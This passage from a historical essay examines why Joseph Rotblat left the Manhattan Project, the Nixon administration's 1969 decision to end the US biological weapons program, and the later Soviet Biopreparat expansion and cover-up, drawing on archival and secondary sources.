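Brown's doubts bear more directly on why Rotblat left. Wellerstein reports a talk in which Brown argued that Rotblat was partly pushed out. French scientists on the project, whom Groves had confined to Canada, wanted to return to liberated Paris and see their old chief Joliot-Curie, by then a known Communist. Their request caused a row between Washington and London. It suited Chadwick to simplify matters by removing everyone who was not British from his team, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, also quotes Chadwick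 on the "very obvious advantages" of having Rotblat back in Liverpool, since he knew more about cyclotrons (machines that accelerate particles) than anyone then in England. After leaving, Rotblat taught nuclear physics for some years to people he knew would join the British atomic program.

These facts better explain why Chadwick was willing to let him go than why he asked. Wellerstein notes that the French dispute surfaced in December 1944, so if Rotblat was right about October, his request came first. Rotblat himself warned in 1985 that he had left out personal matters, and that this did not mean they were unimportant. Brown thinks the departure was far more complicated than the essay suggests, "but no less noble". Rotblat certainly left in December 1944, months before the bomb was ready, and the news about Germany gave him a reason consistent with what he had said about joining, but it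 is much less certain that he went home for reasons of conscience alone.

### Why the others stayed

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because they feared a German bomb, and he wondered for the rest of his life why they had not stopped too. He could not ask them when he left because he was under an order of silence, so his answer draws on earlier conversations and on much later ones.

The reason Rotblat heard most often for staying was curiosity. His colleagues wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others wanted to wait until the war was over, because the bomb might save American lives by ending the fighting with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all of these people a minority with a social conscience. He thought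 most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Curiosity and the war with Japan both led scientists to put off deciding whether to leave the project. They delayed until the test had succeeded and the army had a working design, which left them nothing to withhold.

Robert Wilson, who headed experimental physics at Los Alamos and had Rotblat in his cyclotron group, gave a different account. Wilson came from a Quaker background and had been a pacifist as a graduate student. At Los Alamos he took the lead in organising discussions of what the bomb would mean for society, including one titled "The impact of the gadget on civilization" ("the gadget" was the laboratory's name for the bomb). Lamperti writes that Oppenheimer came to most of these meetings and argued that the work should continue even after Germany's defeat. His main reason was that the world had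 to see the bomb before it could find ways to control the danger, and Wilson let himself be persuaded.

Oppenheimer may well have believed this, but it was a new rationale that no news about an enemy could undermine. The bomb project had begun as a response to an enemy, and he was now defending it as a warning to mankind. The same argument would have justified finishing the bomb even if Japan had surrendered that winter.

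Wilson often urged Oppenheimer to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place, and the news of Hiroshima left him intensely depressed. "Nobody slowed up a bit after VE day," he recalled, referring to the Allied victory in Europe. He said that, given everything he believed in, he would have liked to stop, and he could not understand why he had not, except that "it was not in the air". Twenty-five years after the first test, he wrote that leaving had never occurred to him and that he regretted staying. He was also surprised that none of the hundreds of scientists had left, not knowing that a man from his own group had.

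Wilson's memory is hard to reconcile with his own meetings, where Oppenheimer had addressed whether to continue without the German threat. Oppenheimer may have settled the question so thoroughly that Wilson did not think to reopen it in May 1945. Wilson could not give any reason for staying, whether curiosity, saving soldiers' lives, or his career, so momentum is the most likely explanation in his case.

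### Protest from inside

Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had developed the reactors for making plutonium, tried to change what the government would do with the bomb. They had finished their main work by 1945, so they had more time to think about it than the people at Los Alamos. In June a committee of seven, chaired by the German-born Nobel laureate James Franck, wrote a report for Stimson. Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of the text, and Leo Szilard was another leading member.

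The committee wrote that fear of a German bomb had been the compelling reason for building the weapon so fast. It argued that a surprise attack on Japan would lose America the trust it needed to prevent an arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb to observers from other nations in a desert or on a barren island. It also addressed the argument that Congress and the public would demand a return on the money, answering that Americans accepted keeping poison gas in reserve without using it and would understand the same policy for the bomb.

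Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson, so he left it with Stimson's staff. A few days later Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who advised Stimson's committee on atomic policy, reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

Szilard then tried to reach Truman with a petition. The signers wrote that they had feared atomic attack until recently, and that the defeat of Germany had averted this danger. They asked the president not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy scientists signed the final version, dated 17 July, the day after the first test. Szilard sent it through official channels, by way of Compton. It reached Groves, who kept it until 1 August before passing it to Stimson's office. Truman was still in Germany for the Potsdam conference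 and never saw it. The government kept the petition secret for more than a decade, and it first appeared in full in 1963.

Szilard also asked the physicist Edward Teller to help him collect signatures at Los Alamos. Teller recalled in Los Alamos Science (1983) that he consulted Oppenheimer, who told him that scientists had no right to use their prestige to influence political decisions, and that wise leaders in Washington would decide correctly. Teller mostly felt relieved that he did not have to act on so difficult a matter. His account of himself matches Rotblat's last explanation, that people were content to leave the decision to others. Teller learned years later that Oppenheimer had by then used his own standing to advise immediate bombing.

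The protesters argued about the bomb's use, but even they did not ask the government to stop building it. That July the director of the Chicago laboratory, Farrington Daniels, polled 150 of its scientists on five options, none of which was to end the work. Sixty-nine favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, 23 favoured the most militarily effective use, and three wanted to keep the bomb secret and unused for the rest of the war.

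### Why one departure changed nothing

Rotblat's departure could not have slowed the work much. He had been measuring the gamma rays that accompany fission, which was useful work that others could do. A single resignation matters mainly for the information it gives other people. Vladimir Pasechnik, the Soviet biologist who defected to Britain in 1989, could tell a foreign government about a program it had underestimated, but Rotblat had nobody to tell. Lamperti writes that Rotblat had to promise not to contact his former colleagues again, and Rotblat did not publish his reasons for leaving until 1985.

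The scientists also lacked reliable news about Germany. Rotblat knew what he did because Chadwick confided in him. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Groves's biographer Stan Norris wrote that Groves tried to limit the spread of the Alsos findings to keep the scientists working. Goudsmit, who had made those findings, told a major on Groves's staff that it was wonderful that the Germans had no bomb, because "Now we won't have to use ours." The major replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would of course use it.

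Secrecy hindered the scientists' dissent less within each site than between sites, and between the scientists and the president. General Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted each person to know only his own job, but Oppenheimer and others resisted, and people at Los Alamos talked fairly freely. There was also little division of information within the scientific groups in Chicago, according to *The early development of neutron diffraction*. But Chicago's doubters could not easily find out who at Los Alamos shared their doubts, and their petition to the president had to pass through Groves.

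The project would probably have continued even if Rotblat had been free to speak. By his own estimate, most of his colleagues had no moral scruples to appeal to, and many of those who did were thinking of the soldiers in the Pacific. Wilson, who ran a division and later wished he had left, is the colleague most likely to have followed him. If he and a few other senior people had left at the end of 1944, while Los Alamos was still struggling with the implosion bomb, they might have delayed the project by some months. Nobody can know whether they would have left, because none of them learned in time that a colleague had chosen to quit.

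## The United States ends its biological weapons program in 1969

The American biological weapons program began during World War II and by 1969 had outlasted the Axis powers. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, writes that the United States invested in chemical and biological weapons to counter their possible use, first by the Axis powers and later by the Soviet Union. By 1969 the Army had laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, and weapons meant for use against people and crops. President Richard Nixon ended the program that November.

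The program was small by 1969. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon that the stockpiles amounted to pounds, not tons, though he cannot have been counting the anti-crop agents, which the Army replaced by the ton. He put the cost of agents and delivery systems at $7 million a year. The Manhattan Project at its peak spent that much in about two days, before allowing for inflation. The agents decayed in storage, so the Army had to keep paying for replacements to maintain the arsenal.

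### The review

Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, prompted the review that ended the program. In April 1969 he wrote to Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, recommending an immediate study of chemical and biological weapons, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a State Department guide to the documents. Kissinger ordered the study on 28 May in the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 59*, asking the State and Defense departments, the CIA and two other agencies to examine the threat, current policy and the alternatives. Nixon later said in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that nobody had reviewed the subject for over 15 years.

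Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been asking the United States for years to give up biological weapons before it did so in 1969. When he visited Fort Detrick in the early 1960s, he asked his guide why the country made them, and the guide answered that they were a lot cheaper than nuclear weapons. According to Cross and Klotz in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*, this answer turned Meselson against the program. He thought a country rich enough to own nuclear weapons should want war to be expensive and had no reason to pioneer a cheap way of killing that almost anyone could copy.

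Meselson later encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological weapons. After Nixon's election he ran into Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague, at Boston's airport, and Kissinger asked what they should do about "your thing". The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists a paper that Meselson circulated in September 1969 on the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons in war, which the United States had not ratified.

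Cross and Klotz probably give Meselson too much credit when they write that his reports, which Kissinger brought to Nixon, convinced the president. Laird had asked for the review, and nearly every agency came to the same view. Still, Kissinger asked his colleagues in October whether a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and they all agreed that it could. This was the premise of Meselson's argument, although Kissinger may have thought of it himself.

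The Defense Department submitted its part of the study late, so Kissinger had to extend the deadline to October. Officials then gave Nixon four options. He could keep all the weapons, keep only those meant to incapacitate people, keep research for both attack and defence, or keep research for defence alone.

Only the Joint Chiefs wanted the full arsenal. At a meeting that Kissinger chaired on 30 October, their representative, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, suggested that American forces might use an incapacitating agent to take an island, though he acknowledged that it would kill some people, possibly including children and the elderly (National Security Council, minutes of *NSC Review Group Meeting*, 1969). He also argued that a strict nuclear arms treaty might one day leave the United States facing a strong Soviet biological capability with nothing to match it. Ronald Spiers of the State Department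 thought the others agreed to keep only the research.

### The decision

Nixon opened the National Security Council meeting of 18 November by calling biological and chemical warfare a subject "about which we have little real knowledge". Wheeler, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, argued that the arsenal cost little, that the United States could not verify what its enemies had, and that being unable to respond to an attack would be a catastrophe. The plant at Pine Bluff could start production within 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two or three years.

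Laird replied that biological weapons did not deter anyone and that the government should renounce them but continue research and immunization. Wheeler had already given way, saying that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and would like a minimal defensive program. Secretary of State William Rogers said there was not much disagreement.

A week later, on 25 November, Nixon announced that the United States renounced all methods of biological warfare and would confine its research to defensive measures. He also endorsed the principles of a British draft treaty banning biological warfare. Congress had already restricted the transport, open-air testing and procurement of biological agents in a law of 19 November, according to the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970).

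Nixon's announcement left unclear whether he had also renounced toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Toxins do not multiply or spread from person to person, so they act more like chemical weapons, which Nixon had kept. The Army could have saved its toxins by calling them chemicals. On 31 December, Kissinger ordered a second review in *National Security Study Memorandum 85*. His aide Michael Guhin told him that the toxin program was "not large" and produced only what research required. Meselson circulated another paper, *What Policy for Toxins?*, in January 1970. In February, Nixon renounced toxins too, including those made by chemical synthesis.

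### Why officials thought it safe to stop first

Nixon ended the program without waiting for the Soviet threat that justified it to disappear, and nobody could say how large that threat had ever been. Edward Proctor of the CIA told Kissinger's committee that the agency had no information on Soviet plans. In a summary for the October meeting, the National Security Council staff called the threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable".

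Wheeler treated this ignorance of what the Soviets had as a reason to keep the weapons. Most other officials thought an American arsenal would be of little use whatever the Soviets had. If an enemy spread disease secretly, the United States might not recognise the outbreak as an attack, or know whom to blame. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, estimated that the illness might take two weeks to appear and that retaliation might take another two. If the enemy used disease openly in an all-out war, both sides would probably be using nuclear weapons already. Wheeler himself said the United States would have to answer a biological attack with massive conventional or nuclear force.

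Officials also hedged, roughly as a cautious government would be expected to. Defensive research would protect against a technological surprise, the CIA would keep watching other countries, and the government could rebuild an arsenal in two or three years.

Their reasoning also made verification less of an obstacle. Vannoy and Proctor agreed that the United States could not tell whether another country was producing biological weapons without inspecting its sites, which would normally be a strong objection to a treaty. But William Cargo of the State Department pointed out that this mattered less if the United States was going to limit itself to research anyway, since it would give up nothing further by signing.

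The case Nixon's advisers made for ending the program did not depend on Soviet restraint. If they expected the Soviet Union to follow, they were wrong, because its leaders approved a huge expansion of their own program two years later.

### What made termination possible

The same officials decided in that review to keep chemical weapons, so comparing the two decisions helps to weigh the reasons for ending the biological program. The reason with the strongest evidence is the doubtful military value of biological weapons, because officials expressed their doubts in secret papers before Nixon had anything to justify in public. They doubted the need for the weapons more than their effectiveness. Vannoy thought they would be highly effective against civilians. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ed Regis's history of the program, says that Nixon ended the program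 just when it "had finally reached fruition".

The evidence that nuclear weapons served as a substitute for biological ones is also good. Kissinger asked in October why the United States would need biological weapons if it was using nuclear ones, and his staff made the same point in writing. But opponents of chemical weapons argued that nuclear weapons made chemical ones unnecessary too, and Nixon kept about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, so nuclear weapons cannot be the whole explanation. Chemical weapons acted quickly enough to be useful on a battlefield, American intelligence had firmer evidence of Soviet ones, and Vannoy said the Chiefs would fight to keep them. Because the two programs differed in all these ways, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

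It is harder to show that the program's small budget and constituency made it easier to end. Nobody in the two meetings mentioned jobs or congressional districts, and Wheeler cited the low cost as a reason to keep the weapons. A small program does have fewer people to defend it, and the best evidence of this is how easily the Chiefs gave way. Kissinger remarked in October that the low priority of biological weapons was itself a form of tacit arms control, since high-level interest sometimes raises a program's priority.

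Laird also had a reason to want the program gone. He was responsible for chemical weapons as well, which he thought necessary for deterrence, and he worried that opponents of biological warfare would go on to oppose chemical warfare. He called it a "bad trap" to treat the two together. Giving up biological weapons, which few people valued, might protect the chemical weapons that the armed services wanted, so concern for one program helped to end another. But Mauroni writes that Congress failed to separate the two subjects, and that plans to modernise chemical weapons suffered for it.

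Nixon expected to gain from the decision. He told the meeting that public relations were "very important" and asked for a positive statement presenting the decision as an example of the right leadership. The National Security Council staff had already judged that keeping a full arsenal would do unacceptable political harm. But nearly all his advisers had recommended the same choice, so his remarks are better evidence of how he wanted to present it than of why he made it. The National Security Archive notes that neither he nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in their memoirs.

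### New work for the laboratories

Before they closed the program, officials considered what would happen to its laboratories. At the November meeting Laird praised the government's civilian disease research, and Nixon told him to move some programs to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. "That relaxes the scientists," Nixon said. He may have meant the government's own scientists or outside critics.

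In October 1971, Nixon announced at Fort Detrick that part of the site would become a cancer research centre. This is the best-known new use of the weapons facilities, but it came too late to have won anyone's consent to ending the program in 1969. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) presents the centre as the replacement for the whole weapons laboratory and says that Nixon stopped all research, which is wrong, because the Army continued defensive work there. That defensive work provided the new jobs that were available immediately. According to the book *Germs*, Bill Patrick, who had run Fort Detrick's product development division, stayed on to do it, but his case does not show how many of his colleagues did the same. Part of the Pine Bluff plant became a federal toxicology centre.

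The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Nixon's order had set no deadline for a disposal plan, and Kissinger eventually gave Laird two weeks to produce the plan.

### What survived the order

Nixon promised in public to confine research to defensive measures "such as immunization and safety measures", but his secret order was looser. In the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), Kissinger wrote that the limit did not rule out research into offensive aspects of biological agents if it was needed to decide on defences. Vannoy had argued in October that defensive research was pointless without some offensive weapons to test the defences against. Vincent McRae, of the White House science office, suggested that defensive research could generally be distinguished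 from offensive research because it left out the engineering that would allow quick production. The order did not include McRae's test, so the Army had to judge how much offensive work its defences required.

The CIA kept toxins that the order did not allow. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church, which was investigating the intelligence agencies, learned that the CIA still had about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and a little cobra venom in a Washington laboratory. Some of it had come from Army scientists at Fort Detrick, who had worked with the agency for years. Richard Helms, who was CIA director in 1969 and had attended the November meeting, testified that he had ordered the work to end, but the senators found no written instruction from him.

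Nathan Gordon, the CIA chemist who kept the toxin, said he had understood Nixon's order to apply to the Defense Department. Kissinger had also addressed the November order to the CIA director, but he asked only the Secretary of Defense for a plan to dispose of the stocks. The CIA's only task under the order was to keep monitoring other countries' programs.

William Colby, the CIA director in 1975, told the senators that the officer responsible had also kept the toxin because it had been so costly and difficult to isolate, and especially because the agency would have no way to get more. The difficulty of replacing the toxin would have been a reason to keep it if the agency had still had a lawful use for it, but the money already spent was not.

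## The Soviet Union expands its biological weapons after the United States stops

About two years after Nixon's announcement, Soviet leaders approved what became the largest biological weapons program any country has had. The Soviet Union had run a smaller one since 1928, when, as Leitenberg points out, no other country had one and neither Germany nor the United States was yet an enemy. By the 1960s, however, Soviet leaders were citing the American program to justify their own. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, quotes a former American intelligence analyst who found an index entry for a secret decree of August 1967. In that decree, the leadership reviewed the evidence of an extensive American program and ordered matching preparations. The United States did have a program then, but the decree's reasoning no longer held once Nixon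 gave it up.

### The dates side by side

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| August 1967 | Biological weapons program under way | Secret decree orders preparations to match it |
| November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons | Program stagnant, and some officers doubt its value |
| 1970 or early 1971 | Nixon renounces toxins (February 1970) | Scientists urge the leadership to apply genetics to weapons |
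| 1971 | Army begins destroying its stocks | Government drops its opposition to a separate biological treaty; leadership approves the expansion |
| April 1972 | Signs the Biological Weapons Convention | Signs the Convention |
| May 1972 | Nixon and Brezhnev hold a summit | Nixon and Brezhnev hold a summit |
| 1973 | | Brezhnev issues a further secret decree |
| March 1975 | Convention enters into force | Convention enters into force, and the program now violates it |

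Historians do not know exactly when the Soviet leadership decided to expand the program, because the official papers are still secret. Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971, and Leitenberg places it at the end of 1971. The *Russia Biological Overview* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, describes a secret decree of 1973. These dates are compatible if the leadership approved the expansion in 1971 and set out the detailed program two years later. The scientists made their proposal in 1970 or early 1971, so the decision almost certainly came after Nixon's announcement.

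The Soviet government was negotiating a ban on biological weapons at the same time. It opposed Britain's draft treaty at first but changed its mind in 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then removed a ban on research and a system of on-site verification from the draft. When the Soviet Union ratified the Convention in February 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons. Its leaders had approved the expansion before they signed, so they must have expected to break the treaty.

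Détente, the easing of tension that both governments had pursued since 1969, did not restrain the Soviet Union. Brezhnev, the Communist Party leader, reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" to get their credits and technology, while continuing massive military programs. Zilinskas suggests the new biological weapons program may have helped Brezhnev answer colleagues who disliked détente.

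### Biopreparat

Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which the government presented as a civilian producer of medicines but which took its orders from the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, the section of the Soviet high command that ran biological weapons. The cover was plausible because the country already had a large industry that made drugs and food supplements by similar methods. Some of Biopreparat's work was also civilian. In slides for CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, Leitenberg puts that share at 15 per cent.

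What staff were told about their work depended on their clearance. Most were told that their institute did civilian work, and a smaller group that it was secretly developing defences against biological attack. Only people with the highest clearance were officially told that they were making weapons. At one large institute in Siberia, this was 30 of the 4,200 staff. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought that any adult could have guessed the real purpose.

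Scientists in the military institutes knew about the Convention, but their superiors told them that the Americans were breaking it. Biopreparat scientists say that nobody told them about the Convention. When Pravda, the Party newspaper, reported in 1975 that the Convention had come into force, it left out the articles containing the main prohibitions.

Estimates of the program's size rest on few witnesses. NTI estimates that the program employed about 65,000 people, 30,000 to 40,000 of them in Biopreparat, and spent 100 to 200 million rubles a year at its height. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history in Strategic Studies Quarterly, also gives 65,000. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives 70,000, a figure from Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected to the United States in 1992.

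NTI and Issues in Science and Technology both give 9,000 scientists and engineers in Biopreparat, 15,000 people in the military institutes and 10,000 under the Ministry of Agriculture. Because the figures match, they are probably not independent, and both sets may come from Alibek. Many of these people also did ordinary civilian work. But even if only half of them worked on weapons, far more people had a stake in the Soviet program than in the American one when Nixon ended it in 1969.

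The military gained less from the expansion than one would expect from the numbers. According to CISSM, the Defence Ministry was unenthusiastic about the new methods and kept using some of the old ones. By 1990 scientists had tested newer weapons, but the stockpile still held only older types.

### Who wanted the expansion

The Soviet program might have ended on its own in the late 1960s. Domaradskij said it was so unproductive that the military command considered closing it. Most senior officers had come to think that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, as American officials also concluded in 1969. Soviet biology was also weak. Stalin and Khrushchev had both backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and their governments suppressed the subject until 1964. Zilinskas writes that most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology in the early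 1970s.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist, wanted to close this gap with the West. He joined the Party at 28, became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, and was soon one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the small committee that ruled the country. Zilinskas thinks he decided that promising a weapon was the quickest way to get money for biology. In a remark that may be apocryphal, Ovchinnikov complained that nobody in the Party's Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

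In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum about applying the new biology to weapons. CISSM names three other scientists who took part. Vladimir Pasechnik, who later directed a Biopreparat institute, never read the memorandum, but friends in the Academy told him that Ovchinnikov had modelled it on a physicist's 1938 appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons and had asked for a long commitment on the scale of the Soviet atomic project. The scientists also told the leadership that the Americans were doing similar work. Several people who later worked in the program said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and wanted political influence and money to give to scientists he favoured.

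Like the nuclear scientists in Sagan's account, Ovchinnikov needed a military sponsor. He found one in Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor who had been Stalin's minister of health and had run the military's biological weapons for nearly twenty years. Some of Smirnov's colleagues thought these weapons useless, and Nixon's announcement may have strengthened their case. Ovchinnikov's proposal gave Smirnov an answer to them, because it implied that new science could make the weapons worth having and that the Americans might get them first. The General Staff replaced Smirnov's directorate with the 15th Directorate and kept him in charge until he retired in 1985.

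Most of the witnesses for this account were Biopreparat scientists, who lacked the clearance to know how the high command made decisions. They may have overestimated a fellow scientist's influence relative to the generals'. Zilinskas himself holds that the General Staff made the final decision on what weapons the country needed.

The Politburo does not seem to have scrutinized the case for the program. Andrian Danilevich, a Soviet general who had worked on strategy, recalled that Brezhnev left military matters to his defence minister and trembled when he had to make decisions in nuclear exercises. Vitaly Tsygichko, a Soviet military analyst, said that the General Staff also defined the threats its weapons were supposed to meet, despite "serious conflicts of interest". Very few people in Moscow were cleared to know about the program, so Smirnov, unlike the Joint Chiefs in Washington, had few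 outsiders to persuade.

### How officials kept the American threat alive

After November 1969, the program's defenders had to explain why the United States was still dangerous. All the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings by the KGB, the state security service. Its officers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism. According to CISSM, the officers never presented any evidence.

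The Americans tried to show that they had stopped. Journalists watched the Army dispose of its stocks, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a small team to the former weapons laboratories. The conversion to cancer research had hardly begun, so the visitors saw the laboratories much as the Army had left them, and Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. His complaint was reasonable, because visitors can learn little from an empty laboratory about what its former staff are doing elsewhere.

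Soviet officials claimed the American work had moved to universities and private companies. Visits to Army laboratories could not disprove this, and closing more of them would have gained the Americans nothing. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably used this argument on sceptical generals, with help from the GRU, the military intelligence service, which often exaggerated American strength to win money for weapons. Soviet officials may also have found the story easy to believe, since they were hiding their own program in civilian institutes.

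Two retired Soviet generals publicly made a similar accusation in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1977. They cited American defence budget documents from 1963 and 1970 about research in the 1960s, when the United States openly had a program. Anyone seriously trying to find out whether the threat had survived Nixon's order would have looked for newer evidence. Leitenberg writes that Soviet intelligence never located a site in the United States where secret weapons work could have taken place between 1971 and 1992. There is no sign that the Soviet program's managers reconsidered because of this.

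### Did American disinformation matter?

From the mid-1960s the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence misleading reports about American chemical and biological research, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer secretly working for the United States. After November 1969 they added the claim that the United States was continuing an offensive biological program in secret. Other agencies knew nothing about this. CISSM recounts that in 1971 someone at an FBI briefing realised the implications and alerted the National Security Council, and the government ended the operation by the middle of that year. Nobody has established whether the Americans sent Moscow a correction.

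Raymond Garthoff, the analyst who found the trace of the 1967 decree, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the deception had backfired. He noted that the Soviet leadership intensified its biological work in January 1973, after the false reports had reached it. The 1967 decree gives his argument some support, since it suggests that the leadership reacted to reports of American work.

Leitenberg concluded in 2014 that the deception, carried out through a double agent, had no effect on the Soviet decision to expand the program. He found no mention of it in the available Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 or in any account of the scientists' memorandum, and none of the former officials and scientists he asked had heard of it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the papers date from fifteen years or more after the decision and the agent's reports would have reached only a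 small circle that did not include the scientists. The book that Leitenberg and Zilinskas published in 2012 is less categorical. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes them as calling the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed.

That earlier view seems nearer the truth, and the decision would probably have come anyway. Ovchinnikov's argument depended only on the possibility that the Americans might use the new biology, which was reasonable to fear whether or not Nixon had kept his word, and the scientists needed money regardless of what the Americans did. But a doubter in the General Staff would have found it hard to answer a secret report from a trusted source.

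The deception also makes it harder to tell who knew that the American program had ended. Zilinskas assumes that the chiefs of the KGB and the GRU knew from raw intelligence that it had. If they instead believed the false reports, they may have thought in 1971 that the Americans were cheating. That excuse became less convincing with each year that Soviet intelligence found no hidden program.

### Reasons that did not depend on the American program

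Soviet planners also still had an enemy in China. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and Danilevich recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. Many of the former scientists thought biological weapons were meant for China because of its huge population. On that view, the expansion responded to a growing danger, though not to a Chinese biological weapon.

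Nixon's decision may even have made biological weapons more attractive to the Soviets. CISSM lists the chance of a one-sided advantage among the possible motives, and Zilinskas adds that rivals could not defend themselves against weapons they knew nothing about. An official who thought this way would have seen the American withdrawal as an opportunity, and better proof of it would have encouraged him.

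The weapons that the Soviets built suit these purposes poorly. A secret arsenal cannot deter anybody. NTI describes plans for attacks on American cities, but Leitenberg found that the delivery systems could not have reached any part of the continental United States except Alaska, and that the often-reported missile version never existed. Europe and China were within range. CISSM suggests that the combination of massive research and production with weak means of delivery was possibly a case of weapons-buying "run amok". The war plans are still secret, so this judgment may be unfair to the generals, but the mismatch is roughly what one would expect if the researchers had more say than the people who would have had to use the weapons.

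### Gorbachev and the Western protests

For years, the pressure to end the Soviet program came from abroad. In 1979 an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax, which killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and answered American protests by accusing Washington of harming the Biological Weapons Convention. Foreign scientists could not investigate until 1992. Their team, led by Matthew Meselson, who had campaigned against the American program, traced the outbreak to the plant.

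By November 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Politburo was discussing biological weapons under the name "special problems". CISSM attributes this to negotiations for a chemical weapons ban, which would bring foreign inspectors into the country. The discussion seems to have started from fear of discovery rather than a new judgment about the American threat. The Politburo planned to destroy the stockpiles and the machinery for filling weapons within 18 months, and to keep the rest of the program. The Defence Ministry and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, and destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. Advanced research continued.

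Pasechnik, who directed Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Zilinskas dates his defection to March, but Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, and Leitenberg give late October, and The Spectator (1993) reported that he arrived late in the year. October also fits the timing in Moscow, where by December officials were arguing about how much to tell the West. Pasechnik confirmed what Western governments had suspected for years about the Soviet program and showed them that they had badly underestimated its scale.

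In January 1990 the Soviet Foreign Ministry proposed to tell the West that it was investigating the Sverdlovsk accident and to exchange some information about biological weapons. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict all earlier Soviet claims that the country had never had such weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the proposal the next day. Yazov's objection would have applied to almost any honest way of ending the program, because the government would have had to admit that it had lied since 1975.

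The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990. Leitenberg's 2014 testimony dates it to mid-March, but his own slides give May, and the Kremlin papers confirm the May date. They include detailed notes by the Soviet deputy foreign minister who received the protest, and a letter that Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent to Gorbachev the day after the protest.

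In his letter, Zaikov gave Gorbachev a very selective history of the program and, according to CISSM, added that the Americans were doing the same. Hoffman takes the letter as evidence that Soviet officials lied to one another as well as to the world. He thinks Gorbachev's earlier role is unclear, whereas Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev knew the program was illegal and offensive. Either way, Gorbachev had been told about at least part of the program by 15 May, and he kept denying it to Western leaders.

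Two days after the letter, the American secretary of state, James Baker, raised the subject with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be true, but would check. On 1 August he told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." He alluded to this in his memoirs as "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here". When Alibek brought over a reply that Biopreparat had helped to write, the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, said to him that he, Karpov, knew none of it was true.

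British and American leaders and diplomats raised the Soviet biological weapons program as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Western experts first visited Soviet sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than when they arrived. After visiting American sites, the Soviets accused the United States of continuing its own weapons work.

Gorbachev had agreed to large cuts in nuclear and conventional forces, which mattered far more to Soviet power than biological weapons did, so military value cannot explain why the biological weapons program escaped cuts. Leitenberg attributes its survival to Gorbachev's political weakness and the military's lies. By 1990 Gorbachev was losing Eastern Europe, facing demands for independence in the Baltic republics and food shortages in Moscow, and relying on hard-liners. Britain and the United States did not want to weaken him further, so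 although Washington publicly accused Moscow of violating the Convention, they kept the details quiet and tried to settle the matter in private.

### Yeltsin's order and the failed inspections

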